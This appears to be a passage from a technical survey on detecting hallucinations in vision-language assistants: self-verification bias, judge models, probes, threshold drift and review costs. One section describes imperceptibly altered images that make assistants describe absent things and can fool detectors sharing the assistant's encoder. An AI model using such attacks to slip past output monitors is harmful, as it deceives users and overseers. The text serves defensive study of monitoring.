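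### Checking one's own answers

When an assistant judges its own answers, the detector has the same encoder, training data and learned associations as the assistant. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this setup in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered the questions, then judged its answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

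The researchers then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six models, with the source of each answer hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the judge's own. A judge that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

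Even when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

A narrower check, the researchers' MirageCheck, worked better. The model gives a second answer and turns the difference between its two answers into a question about the image. It answers that question with both earlier answers hidden, then picks whichever earlier answer fits the new one. In a comparison of checking methods, MirageCheck reduced misses from 73% to 40%, but the reported scores imply that false alarms rose from about 16% to 38%.

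Jin and colleagues also tested a complete system in which the model used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds. With ordinary self-checking, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it stayed at about 41%, so the better check prevented the decline but corrected few errors overall.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model is good enough. The table shows how well several detectors in *HalluWord* marked the incorrect words in answers from five assistants.

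| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best probes on the assistant's own hidden states | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on labelled words | 70.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash as judge | 69.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 70.5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's score may be too high because it was one of the two models that labelled the words. If it missed an error both when labelling and when judging, the benchmark might not count the miss. Gemini-3.8-Flash labelled none of the words and scored almost as well, so the strongest judges still seem to beat the probes.

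Better assistants may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found this in text-only models and attributed it partly to weaker models making more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

### New images and new assistants

A detector may also fail because its training data didn't resemble the images or answers it scores. The trained judge in reward-guided decoding gave the better of two answers a higher score in 82% of held-out pairs from the same sources as its training data. Mañas and colleagues measured 68% on 5,000 pairs from another collection, VLFeedback. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge's advantage over chance fell by nearly half. Part of the drop may come from VLFeedback's different criteria for the better answer, not from missed hallucinations.

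Other detectors show drops of very different sizes. In *UHP Detection* (2026), all 18 reported scores fell by between 0.1 and 15.3 points when the researchers trained on one hallucination benchmark and tested on another. Performance can also depend on which dataset is used for training. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a detector for LLaVA-1.5 that reached an AUROC of 0.867 when trained on POPE and tested on Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs, but only 0.748 when trained on Pascal VOC and tested on POPE.

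Medical images can be harder still. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The benchmarks may also differ in other ways, so the medical content may not explain the gap. A detector can also fail to transfer from one medical dataset to another. In the text-only tests of *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), one detector scored 0.954 on the kind of biomedical questions it was trained on, but 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of exam questions.

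Replacing the assistant is a particular problem for detectors that read its internal values. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of hallucination in the attention patterns of both assistants it examined, but the patterns differed. *HalluWord* trained a probe on LLaVA-1.5's labelled answers and used unlabelled answers to convert other assistants' hidden states into a form the probe could read. On four other assistants, the probe's F1 was 2.5 to 12 points lower than that of the best probe trained on each assistant's own labelled answers.

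Judges that read only the image and the answer seem to transfer better to new assistants, as M-HalDetect's success on mPLUG-Owl suggested. The trained judge in *HalluWord* was trained on five assistants, and scored an average of 70.1% on those and 64.5% on a sixth. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no training for the task, dropped by almost as much, from 70.5% to 65.8%. Most of the trained judge's decline therefore seems to come from the sixth assistant's errors being harder to detect.

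### What new data does to a threshold

A threshold can stop working even if the detector still ranks claims equally well. Suppose the scores of correct and hallucinated claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to catch 80% of hallucinations and flag 10% of correct claims. On new images, all scores shift together, either up or down, by one standard deviation. AUROC stays at 0.93, but the shares of hallucinations caught and correct claims flagged change substantially. In the table, 10% of claims are hallucinations in each case.

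| | Original images | New images, lower scores | New images, higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 80% | 44% | 97% |
| Correct claims flagged | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| Errors among claims shown | 2.4% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| All claims flagged | 17% | 5% | 45% |

With lower scores, the share of displayed claims that are false more than doubles, and with higher scores, the user loses nearly two fifths of the correct claims. The error rate rises further if the assistant also makes more mistakes on the new images. If 30% of its claims were false before filtering, about 20% of those displayed in the lower-score case would be false. A conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it holds only if new data resemble the calibration data.

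Labeling a sample of the new images and recalibrating on it can correct a shift like this one, but not a loss of AUROC.

### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can also alter an image, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that an assistant describes things that aren't there. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that such attacks work mainly through the image encoder. A detector that uses the same encoder may therefore make the same mistake and give the false description a good score.

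Malik and colleagues tested captions, answers to questions and harmful outputs, not a deployed hallucination filter, so the risk to filters is an inference from their results.

One defence against altered images is to use an encoder trained to resist them. This improved captions and answers under attack, but it requires retraining the assistant around the new encoder. Another defence is to change each image randomly before the assistant processes it. This needs no retraining and brought ordinary assistants close to the specially trained ones, with little loss on normal images. However, the tests used attackers who didn't know about the random changes, and an attacker who did might find a way around them.

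### Defences and their costs

Giving the detector a different encoder means loading another model and processing the image twice. A different encoder helps most when the assistant's features lack the necessary evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that this was true of 16% of LLaVA-1.6's attribute errors and 30% of Qwen2.5-VL's. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, replacing some of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2 features improved its answers about visual details but made it worse at following instructions. Weaker instruction following may matter less for a detector, which only has to produce a score.

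An operator can also run two detectors and withhold a claim if either flags it. If each misses a share m of hallucinations and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

Share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

The table uses m = 20%. The middle two rows show what would happen if detectors' misses were as correlated as the answers in Bugaud's study.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|
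| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.53 (different families) | 12% |
| 0.67 (same family) | 15% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

The second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector independently flags 10% of correct claims, the pair flags 19%. In the worst case, the two detectors miss the same hallucinations but raise different false alarms, so running the second detector only removes more correct text.

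Combining detectors helps more when they use different kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues combined word position with seven probes in stages. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention-based probes, SVAR and PAS, raised AUPRC by only 0.02. Two probes that compare image and text features then added 0.08, and the other three added 0.10. A test with blank images helps explain the difference. When the researchers replaced each photograph with a plain grey image but kept the caption, SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, so they were barely using the picture. An operator could run the same test before adding another detector.

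The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained to verify its own answers would tend to accept its own errors. Developers may still return to self-checking because a separate judge requires extra resources, and *When to Rethink* gives this as a reason for such training.

Monitoring how often the filter flags claims takes almost no effort and needs no labels. In the threshold example, the flag rate changes from 17% to 5% or 45%, which would be obvious after a few hundred claims. But the flag rate doesn't measure whether the flags are right. It could fall because the assistant has improved or because the detector is missing more errors. A single altered image wouldn't visibly change the rate.

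To measure misses, people have to check some of the claims that the filter lets through. At an error rate of 2.4%, a reviewer who checked 1,000 claims would find about 24 misses, and at 30 seconds per claim the work would take more than eight hours. Checking more claims about hard images would find misses faster, but the operator would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

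Using models to select the cases for review saves time but can hide shared errors. The labels in *HalluWord* came from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus, which marked exactly the same words in 83% of answers. *HalluWord* kept the matching labels and had human reviewers work mostly on the answers where the models disagreed. An operator who does the same should also have people check a random sample of the answers where the models agree, since an error that both models miss would otherwise never reach a reviewer.
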